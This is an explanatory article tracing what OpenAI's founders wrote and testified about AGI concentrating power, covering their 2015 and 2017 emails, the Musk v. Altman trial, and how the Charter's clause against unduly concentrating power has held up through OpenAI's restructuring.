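# What OpenAI's founders and documents have said about AGI concentrating power

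## Why OpenAI was founded: the fear that one company would control AGI

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders said they started it partly because a single company might otherwise control a very capable artificial intelligence. They have raised that danger many times since, including in private emails, a 2018 charter and a 2024 newspaper op-ed.

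OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans." The Charter's definition could in principle be tested job by job, while the looser one leaves open which abilities count. Superintelligence is a stage beyond AGI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that two of OpenAI's founders now want AI labs to agree on how smart a superintelligence may get.

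Power is concentrated when one actor, or a few, can decide matters for everyone else and nobody can easily check them. A company that alone owned AGI might gain this power without breaking any law, just by having its machines do most of the valuable work.

Four founders matter most here. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and coaches startups, in 2015. Greg Brockman left the payments company Stripe, became OpenAI's first chief technology officer, and is now its president (Kahn, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, was the first research director. His company is now Safe Superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-chaired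 OpenAI with Altman until early 2018, when he left after a quarrel over who would control it. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX (The Next Web, *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*).

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case made much of the founders' correspondence public. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed too late. It did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so readers still have to judge what the founders owed one another from what they wrote.

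### "Someone other than Google"

On the evening of May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not." In that case, he went on, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI," with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world and startup-like pay for the people building it. Musk answered two hours later: "Probably worth a conversation." (TechEmails, in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, reproduces the exchange from the court file.)

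Altman assumed AI would be built and asked only who should build it. He didn't say why it shouldn't be Google. Musk gave a reason when he testified in April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He said Google had all the money, computers and talent, and "There was no counterbalance." He also recalled Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI. OpenAI's lawyer told the same jury that Musk really cared about beating Google. Both sides were arguing a lawsuit more than a decade after the events. The 2015 email fits either account, since fear of Google and a desire to beat it would both be reasons to start a rival lab.

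By June 24 Altman had a plan, recorded in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The lab would try to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment," which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest." Seven to ten researchers would begin the work. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world." Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

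Under Altman's plan, everyone would get to use the technology, but five men from the technology business would decide the unclear cases. He did not explain who would choose their successors or who could remove them. The unclear cases include the decisions that give the owner of a general AI power over other people, such as whether a government may use it against its rivals and whether to release a version that could do serious harm. Altman did propose some checks, but they applied to the staff and not to the five. Whoever ran the team would probably not sit on the board, and the researchers' financial upside would not depend on what they built.

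In November Altman proposed a new plan in which he, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity," and the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. Musk objected to the tie to YC, not to the board's veto, and thought an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit would probably work better. OpenAI (2024) later published that remark as evidence that he had questioned the nonprofit form from the start.

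Within days of OpenAI's launch, Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, questioned its talk of a good outcome for all, asking "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" in remarks excerpted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015). He added that some of the backers had libertarian views that the public might not share.

### Drafting the announcement

Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening paragraphs. Both drafts named concentration of power as the thing to avoid, but the published text did not.

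| Version | Wording on power and distribution |
|---|---|
| Musk's draft, December 8, 2015 | spread AI widely so that its power "is not overly concentrated" |
| Altman's draft, an hour later | AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few" |
| Announcement as copied on launch day, December 11 | AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" |
| Announcement on OpenAI's site today | AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" |

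A promise to distribute something is weaker than a promise not to concentrate power, because a company can distribute a product to a billion people and still decide alone what it does, what it costs and who loses access. Musk had also written of AI evolving "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity," the only phrase in either draft about people steering the technology together, but Altman cut it in his rewrite. OpenAI returned to the worry about concentration in 2018, when it promised in its Charter not to enable uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power."

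The word "safely" is missing from the sentence on the page that OpenAI (2015) hosts today. It appears in the copy of the press release that Conn (2015) posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, and in the passage that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the next day. A blogger was already quoting the shorter version on December 17. The change removed the sentence's only limit on how far distribution should go.

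The announcement was written to recruit researchers, which limits its weight as evidence of what the founders feared. Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent," and Brockman had written in November that the message should above all appeal to researchers. But the same fear appears in emails the founders had no plan to publish. In February 2016, during an exchange about salaries, Musk told Brockman that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was causing him "extreme mental stress." He wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given "their one mind to rule the world philosophy." Musk was describing a competitor and offered nothing to support the description, and it isn't clear whether the "one mind" was a machine or a person. The email is still good evidence of what Musk himself feared, because he was writing privately.

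### Many agents and one bad actor

The founders' remedy for the danger of a single very powerful AI was to have many AIs. At the launch, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether an open AI would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman replied that people already contain Dr. Evil because most humans are good and act together, and he thought "many, many AIs" would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly stronger than anything else if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

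In March 2016, Brockman answered questions from a *Wired* fact-checker after clearing his answers with Musk. He wrote that AI should extend the wills of individual people, and that a large number of agents "with about the same capabilities" could together restrain a single user who meant harm, though he "wouldn't claim we have all the answers."

The argument holds only if the agents are roughly equal, defence is feasible, and the agents do what their owners want. Publishing research does not make the agents equal, because whoever owns the most computers gets the most out of the same paper. Defence is not feasible if one user can do irreparable damage in an afternoon, even if most users mean well.

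Musk told Altman in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016) that he wanted "democratization," meaning that no one company or small set of individuals would control advanced AI. He thought even a well-meaning owner was dangerous because an "evil dictator" or a foreign intelligence agency might steal the system. At that point he was mainly concerned about people misusing AI, and he did not expect it to develop a will of its own "right off the bat."

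### The case against openness

On January 2, 2016, an acquaintance whose name is redacted in the court file emailed Musk to say that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. The email linked to the blog post *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), which remains the clearest statement of this objection.

Scott Alexander replaced Dr. Evil with a race between two other characters. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could escape control, so he tests his for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, so he skips the tests. He therefore wins any fair race, and the only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on without testing it, so full openness lets the most careless person in the world determine how soon AI is switched on.

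Alexander's argument depends mainly on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff," a jump from feeble to superhuman AI so fast that nobody has time to build a balance of equals. The other is that such a system is difficult to control, in which case it hardly matters who owns it. Alexander granted that if progress was slow and control easy, the question of who controls the AIs would be the right one and OpenAI's approach would make the most sense. His example of a hard takeoff was an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and Kahn describes an industry spooked by it. But the proof took eleven years of visible progress, with several labs competing, which looks more like Alexander's slow case, though slow progress doesn't settle whether control is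 easy.

He was less persuasive on power. He argued that governments break up companies that grow too strong, and that even a world run by Larry Page would not be comparable to human extinction. He may be right, but his first point depends on a government noticing in time, and it doesn't address the possibility that a government itself controls the AI.

Other critics thought the problems began before OpenAI published any code. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a credible competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous by drawing it into a race, and that sharing results helps less careful groups join. A writer for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, took both fears seriously and argued for a compromise between complete secrecy and complete openness, because both "seem really bad."

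### What Sutskever's reply gave up

Musk forwarded the objection to his three colleagues, and Sutskever replied within the hour, accepting its reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware." It would therefore make sense for the lab to be less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science." He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes." Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

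This is a sensible answer to Alexander, but it removes the main support for the argument about many agents, which depended on other people having comparable AI. People who receive only the benefits lack comparable AI and get only what the lab decides to give them. Selling or giving away access to a strong system narrows the gap, but the lab can withdraw that access and keep its best model for itself. OpenAI would also become less open just as the technology became powerful enough for a balance of power to matter. From then on, protection against one company controlling AGI would depend on OpenAI's good conduct. Musk's worry about theft applies to OpenAI as much as to Google.

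OpenAI's public position moved partway toward its private one within months. Three weeks before Sutskever's email, Altman told Levy that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." By March, Brockman told *Wired* that giving away research was best for now but might not be later, and that the benefits should go to the world "rather than any one institution."

When Musk later accused the company of abandoning openness, OpenAI (2024) published Sutskever's email and Musk's "Yup" in reply to show that the mission had never implied open-sourcing AGI. The email supports the company on that narrow point. But in the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before Sutskever's remark that the early openness was for recruitment.

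If a single lab was going to hold the science, the remaining safeguard was to give the public a say in how the lab used it. In a 2016 *New Yorker* profile, quoted in a 2023 essay in *The New Atlantis*, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to let "wide swaths of the world" vote for the members of a new board that would govern AI, and that he had been reading James Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention for guidance. He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking, "Why do these f***ers get to decide what happens to me?"

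The essayist concluded that Altman's project had two incompatible parts, one open and democratic, the other closed and autocratic. "Incompatible" may be too strong, since Madison's convention was also a few dozen men meeting behind closed doors, and it produced an elected government. But its members wrote down how the elections would work and submitted the document for ratification. Altman's plans of June and November 2015 contained no election and no date for handing over control.

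## The 2017 emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

In the summer of 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computing, and then had to agree on who would control it. In a June update that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that "95% of progress" came from running big experiments quickly. He explained that an academic lab could once compete with Google because Google's larger cluster of machines only let it run more experiments side by side. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) in one experiment, so the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

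In July Sutskever said that OpenAI had 600 GPUs and that he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000. He believed that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware. Musk, the biggest backer of OpenAI, gave the organization roughly $38 million in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

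Sutskever also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage," possibly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. Whoever ran the company would control that hardware. In January 2016, he had worried about someone unscrupulous having an "overwhelming amount of hardware."

By mid-July Musk was saying that the nonprofit might no longer be the right form, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Musk sent them an article about China's AI plans and warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." Brockman proposed three stages in reply: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)." On August 11 OpenAI's software beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering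 event" for the next step.

### Four seats instead of three

Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, spoke with Brockman and Sutskever in late August and sent Musk a summary, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. As she understood them, their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI." They wanted a guarantee that power over the company would spread to others after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the three other founders. Until then, Zilis thought, they would let Musk have "near full control" if he spent five to ten hours a week on the work and accepted some way of overruling him in extreme cases.

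So the two men were willing to have one person in charge for a while. Their deadline fits Sutskever's July forecast that four years was the earliest OpenAI might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment. A handover after two or three years would come before control of the company could mean control of AGI. Musk replied to Zilis within seven minutes. "This is very annoying," he wrote, and asked her to encourage them to start a company.

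The talks continued anyway. According to a text message of September 4, Musk was demanding 50 to 60 percent of the shares. The board mattered more than the shares, though, because under the proposal "all the power rests with the board," according to another message in the same exchange. At that point Musk was to have three seats or a quarter of the board, whichever was larger.

On September 13 Musk asked Sutskever to let the first investors, mostly Musk himself, appoint "four (not three)" directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three other seats, elected by the ordinary shareholders. Three seats each could have led to deadlock, but a fourth gave Musk a majority. He said that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly." The board would grow to 12 people, or probably 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world,"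 and his share of the votes would fall to 25 percent, which he called his "min comfort level." Adding or removing a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors.

| Directors on the board | Musk's appointees | Musk's share of votes | Votes needed to add another director |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 44% | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 11 |
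| 16 | 4 | 25% | 15 |

Musk would lose his majority as soon as an eighth director joined. But his rule implies, though he did not say so, that any two directors could keep the eighth out. Two of his four appointees could therefore keep the board at seven and preserve his majority. Any two of the other three founders could also block a new director, but they would gain nothing by it because they would remain in the minority. They also could not remove one of Musk's appointees without the votes of at least three of his four appointees.

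This is an inference from one email, and it assumes that Musk's appointees would vote as he wished. His own figure of 25 percent rests on the same assumption. Musk may not have intended any of it. He wrote after midnight, said he was "super tired," and called the plan approximately right. He didn't expect to fill his four seats immediately, and he thought that if everyone else on the board opposed the founders, "we should probably lose." Requiring near-unanimity is also a reasonable way to stop anyone from packing a board. But Musk left out a date by which his control had to end, which Zilis had reported as non-negotiable.

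Two days later, Musk's wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh both profit and the public purpose named in its founding papers. Musk intended to move OpenAI into the new company.

### "A bad idea to create a structure"

On September 20, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts," which he and Brockman had both signed. They said they had been about to make their final commitment the day before when they realized they'd made a mistake. They said they had kept quiet about several worries because they were afraid of losing Musk and Altman as partners, and had not thought seriously about what success would mean because doing so "seemed so hubristic."

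They first said that the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation showed otherwise. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated being a chief executive. They expected him to keep absolute control as the company made real progress, "despite current intent to the contrary."

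Musk had evidently told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They thought this power would fade just when they needed it. In an ordinary startup, a founder who loses his best engineers may lose the company. But once the company was on track to AGI, they wrote, it would be "much more important than any individual," and Musk could carry on without them.

They told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship." Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and they shared his fear. They therefore objected to any arrangement "where you could become a dictator if you chose to," when another structure could avoid that possibility.

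The example about the chief executive's title is weak evidence of what Musk would do with AGI. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that example, because it concerns what a structure permits rather than what Musk secretly wanted. A person can be sincere in 2017 and change his mind when he's close to having the most powerful technology in the world. If nobody can remove him by then, his earlier sincerity won't help anyone else. Musk could have replied that he would have only a quarter of the votes on a board of 16, which is hardly a dictatorship, but that answer depends on the board actually growing to that size.

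The weak point is that Sutskever and Brockman didn't describe the "other structure." They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable," but didn't say who could fire them. Their reasoning also applies to Altman, or to anyone else who ran the company. The email warned about one person controlling AGI, but a board that no single director dominated could still leave a handful of people in charge of it, which would be an oligarchy.

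Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment during the negotiation, because they didn't know what he was trying to achieve. His reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked. "How does it connect to your political goals?" But they praised him as a real counterbalance to Musk, and said that he had "stood his ground" over long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question.

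They explained that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions, and had told themselves that "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" They compared this attitude to that of AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. The admission makes the email more credible, since people rarely invent unflattering motives for themselves. It also shows how close the two came to accepting terms they now described as a path to dictatorship.

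Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He told them they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. In a second message, he withdrew the terms they had been discussing. Altman replied only that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", and neither man answered the argument about control.

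By September 22 Brockman and Sutskever had agreed to keep the nonprofit. Altman told Zilis that he had lost a lot of trust in them and needed ten days away to think. He complained that their messages had been inconsistent and at times childish.

Keeping the nonprofit stopped Musk's plan but did not provide the money for computers. In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google," and he soon argued that only Tesla could hope to catch up with it. Sutskever and Brockman had warned in their September email about relying on Tesla, whose duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. Musk left in February.

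### Which emails the public got to read

Musk's lawyers put the September 20 email into the court record in November 2024. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with the doubts about Altman. OpenAI responded on December 13 with a post that reprints the whole email but quotes only the criticism of Musk in its commentary.

OpenAI also left out Zilis's August note. In its post, OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms because unilateral control "would be contrary to the mission," but it doesn't mention that Brockman and Sutskever had reportedly been willing to give him nearly full control for two or three years. Each side had a reason to publish what embarrassed the other, and only OpenAI seems to have published Musk's board proposal. OpenAI wrote in the heading that he demanded "absolute control," but the proposal describes control that would shrink to 25 percent.

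Black bars cover other passages, including the lines after Brockman's mention of a government project. The copies also differ in small ways. In OpenAI's post, Altman's reply has the same time stamp as Musk's first, while the court version dates it to the next morning, after he'd had a night to see how Musk took the email. OpenAI attributes the message about 50 to 60 percent of the shares to Zilis, and the archive attributes it to Brockman. The attribution matters because an admission from Musk's own go-between would be better evidence against him than a claim by someone on the other side of the negotiation. The dictatorship argument reads the same in both versions. But the published emails include none between September 13 and September 20, so nobody outside the case can be sure that the "current structure" Sutskever and Brockman rejected was exactly the one Musk had described a week earlier.

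### The founders under oath

At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, Altman testified on May 12 that he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand for complete control. Bloomberg Government reported that, according to Altman, Musk said he wanted it only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. If that is right, Musk rejected the guarantee that Zilis had described. Altman had reason to present Musk badly, but Zilis had none, and her note from the time shows that the others were asking for a binding limit.

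Altman recalled a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. By Altman's account, Musk answered that maybe it "should pass to my children" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman was paraphrasing from memory after more than eight years. Still, Musk's board proposal left that possibility open, because it attached the right to appoint four directors to an investment, which heirs can inherit.

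Altman also said that Musk had first asked for 90 percent of the equity and then for smaller amounts that were "always a majority," according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The American Bazaar reported that, as Altman recalled, Musk justified his share by saying that a single tweet from him would make the company "instantly worth a ton." Altman said that he and the other founders decided not to give up control to make financing easier.

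Musk described the same talks as an attempt to protect a charity. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told the jury that he had not opposed a for-profit arm, but that "the tail shouldn't wag the dog." He said profits would be limited and the for-profit would cease to exist once someone had "figured out" AGI. His September 13 proposal contains neither condition. Musk's lawyer relied on Altman's one-line reply about the nonprofit, and Musk testified that he kept funding OpenAI because of such commitments. OpenAI's lawyer countered that Musk had already stopped his $5 million quarterly donations in May 2017, though Bloomberg Government reported that he kept paying the rent until 2020.

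Both men said they had wanted to keep AGI from coming under any one person's control, as Jamaica Gleaner (2026) noted. For Musk, that fear could also be a reason to hurry. Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, said that when Musk announced his departure at a staff meeting in February 2018, he wanted to build AGI very fast because he was "very worried" that someone else would do the wrong thing with it. Achiam said he told Musk this was reckless, and Musk called him a jackass. Brockman remembered Musk saying that there was no purpose in safety work "if the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not." Achiam and Brockman both hold valuable stakes in OpenAI, but their accounts agree with what Musk was writing about Google that winter.

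Musk's lawyer read out an August 2017 entry from Brockman's private journal, in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and noted that it would take him to $1 billion. The lawyer put Brockman's current stake at $30 billion. Jurors also saw an email from Musk's wealth manager, who reported that Altman had given Brockman a $10 million deal and predicted that Brockman would feel "greater allegiance toward Sam." Brockman conceded that Musk had not known about the deal beforehand.

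A lawyer chose these lines to hurt Brockman, but they fit what he and Sutskever had already admitted in September 2017, that money was guiding their decisions. The lines don't refute the argument about dictatorship, because Brockman may have wanted a billion dollars and also been right that Musk's structure was dangerous. The $10 million makes him a less independent judge between Musk and Altman, although a month later he signed an email that questioned Altman's motives too.

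Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me," and OpenAI's lawyers produced a November 2015 text in which he already worried about Musk's influence as the lab's funder. He had also come to distrust Altman, and in 2023 he wrote a memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." He testified that Altman's behavior did not serve "any grand goal," including building safe AGI, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

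The board fired Altman in November 2023, with Sutskever's help. Employees protested, and Altman was back in five days. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had predicted that the staff's power to leave would not restrain whoever ran OpenAI. The staff had a great deal of power, but they used it to bring Altman back. Sutskever said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He had put its survival ahead of his own judgment about Altman, much as he'd warned would happen once the company mattered more than any individual.

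Much of the trial concerned Altman's and Musk's character. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central question as whether either man could put AI safety ahead of money and control. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman had tried to make OpenAI depend less on its leader's character by refusing a structure that would work only if the person at the top was good. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, raised a danger that would exist even if both men were good. He told the court that whichever company develops AGI first would have "a very big advantage" and an increasing lead over everyone else.

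The jurors did not have to choose between these accounts. They deliberated for about two hours on May 18, and the verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). Their finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). A decision on the merits would not have settled the 2017 dispute about control either, because Musk's claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

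Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit ran out was a factual question. She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot," according to Fortune (2026).

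## The Charter's promise not to "unduly concentrate power"

The founders' 2017 emails were not binding, and the public did not read them until 2024. In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI publicly addressed the founders' fear in a short Charter. It has four headings: broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. Under the first, OpenAI commits "to use any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's benefit and to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI" that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power."

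Altman had emailed Musk a draft on April 2 and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The draft, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains the Charter's power clause word for word. Before publishing, OpenAI deleted "creative" from the phrase "creative work" in the definition of AGI, so that routine and physical work counts too.

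Musk's two words show that he saw the clause and didn't object, but not that he gave it much thought. A week earlier, Zilis had told him that Altman was considering letting four or five large corporations invest, with returns capped at 50 times their investment. She said the companies seemed willing to invest "just for access reasons." So OpenAI was promising not to concentrate power while talking to a few big companies that wanted access to its work.

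Later that month, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a House subcommittee that the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

### What the clause covers

"Any influence" includes influence OpenAI could gain by building AGI, advising a government or helping another lab. The clause mentions AI as well as AGI, so since 2018 it has applied to whatever OpenAI was selling, even before AGI arrives.

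The phrase "avoid enabling uses" is narrower. It fits a customer who uses OpenAI's technology to gain power, such as a government that buys a system to watch its opponents. It fits less well with the founders' original concern, that one company would own the technology. That company could become very powerful even if nobody objected to any single use of it. OpenAI's own business might count as a "use of AI," but then OpenAI would be the one judging whether its business unduly concentrates power.

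OpenAI did not define "unduly." The word implies that some concentration of power is acceptable, and some has to be, because any useful tool gives its buyers an advantage over people who lack it. A flat ban would stop OpenAI from selling to a police force or a large bank. But OpenAI set no threshold, such as a share of the market or of the world's computing power. It also named nobody to decide when power had become too concentrated, and specified no remedy if it broke the promise. Honest readers could therefore disagree about whether a contract with an army violates the clause, and its wording would not settle the matter.

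### Stopping to help a competitor

OpenAI was more specific about racing. It worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions," so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

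OpenAI kept plenty of discretion here too. It would work out the details case by case, and presumably decide for itself whether a competitor was value-aligned. The promise also applies only if the other project would get there "before we do," so it never applies if OpenAI expects to build AGI first. Still, this promise lets critics ask a more specific question than "unduly" does. Anyone who thinks a careful competitor will probably build AGI by the end of 2028 can ask OpenAI why it is still competing.

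OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities," because advocacy alone would not be enough. In principle, this is consistent with the stop-and-assist clause, since OpenAI would lead until a trustworthy project was further ahead and then help that project. But staying at the cutting edge costs so much that only a few labs can do it, which makes each of them a possible holder of concentrated power. It also requires investors and employees who would lose a great deal if OpenAI stopped.

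Joining another leading project might itself concentrate power. In a March 2019 draft announcement, OpenAI described the commitment as being "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization," even if its investors got nothing. If one of two leading labs joins the other, the race between them ends, but neither can act as a check on the other any longer. Such a merger also works against the founders' early hope of many roughly equal agents. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, credits commercial competition with helping to prevent "a concentration of power."

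A merger could still be the better choice if the alternative is two labs skipping safety tests to beat each other. Much would depend on who controlled the merged lab. The Charter requires the other project to have good values and care about safety, but it sets no condition on control, so one person could own the whole project. Under the stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI could give its staff and computers to a project with the kind of structure that Sutskever and Brockman refused Musk in 2017.

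### From investors' contracts to a published page

The Charter gained legal weight in March 2019, when OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company to raise money for computing. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own any returns beyond that. The cap limited how much of the wealth from AGI could go to a few shareholders.

According to the draft announcement, the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, even if it cost them their entire stake. Only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety."

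Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee, lawyers and a law professor, explained how the authorities could enforce the Charter. The company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit." The nonprofit's board managed the company, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee the nonprofit. If the board had let the company ignore the Charter, either attorney general could have stepped in. To enforce the power clause, though, an attorney general would have had to be willing to argue in court about what "unduly" means.

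In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health and education. The attorneys general objected, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed the conversion on October 28, 2025, and removed the profit caps, explaining that they had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many AGI companies. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the shares, worth about $130 billion.

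OpenAI gave up another safeguard at the same time. It had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from the technology that Microsoft, its largest outside investor, had a right to use. Both arrangements ended, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They had done more to address concentrated power than the Charter did because they specified in advance who would control AGI, although the nonprofit's board was itself a small group.

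OpenAI kept the Charter after the conversion. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions for not objecting, including that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. A lawyer in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got." In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new company (the PBC) would publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." California can take disputes over the agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

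But the Charter is legally weaker than it was. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the company's certificate of incorporation omits the stop-and-assist commitment, and concluded that the commitment does not legally bind the company. The same reasoning would apply to the power clause, which neither attorney general listed among the terms the certificate had to contain.

California did not protect the Charter's wording either. The nonprofit must approve any change to the company's mission, and must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it does. The agreement also mentions changes to the "PBC Delaware charter," but that means the certificate of incorporation, not the Charter. OpenAI could apparently rewrite the power clause without notifying California, though the attorney general might reply that OpenAI agreed to follow the version "as published" in October 2025.

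### Is concentrated power a safety issue?

The company's directors must now ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide "safety and security issues." On other matters they weigh those interests against the mission and the interests of people the company affects. In 2019 OpenAI put the whole Charter ahead of profit, whether or not an issue concerned safety.

How OpenAI interprets "safety and security" makes a large difference now. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is clearly a safety issue, but a contract that gives one government ministry or one bank a decisive advantage might not be. If it isn't, directors may weigh the Charter's clause on concentrating power against the contract's revenue. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI has not publicly explained its interpretation.

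Outsiders also have little recourse if the directors choose the revenue. In Delaware, only large shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's stated purpose. According to Not For Private Gain, there were no known reported cases of shareholders doing so as of May 2025, more than a decade after the law passed.

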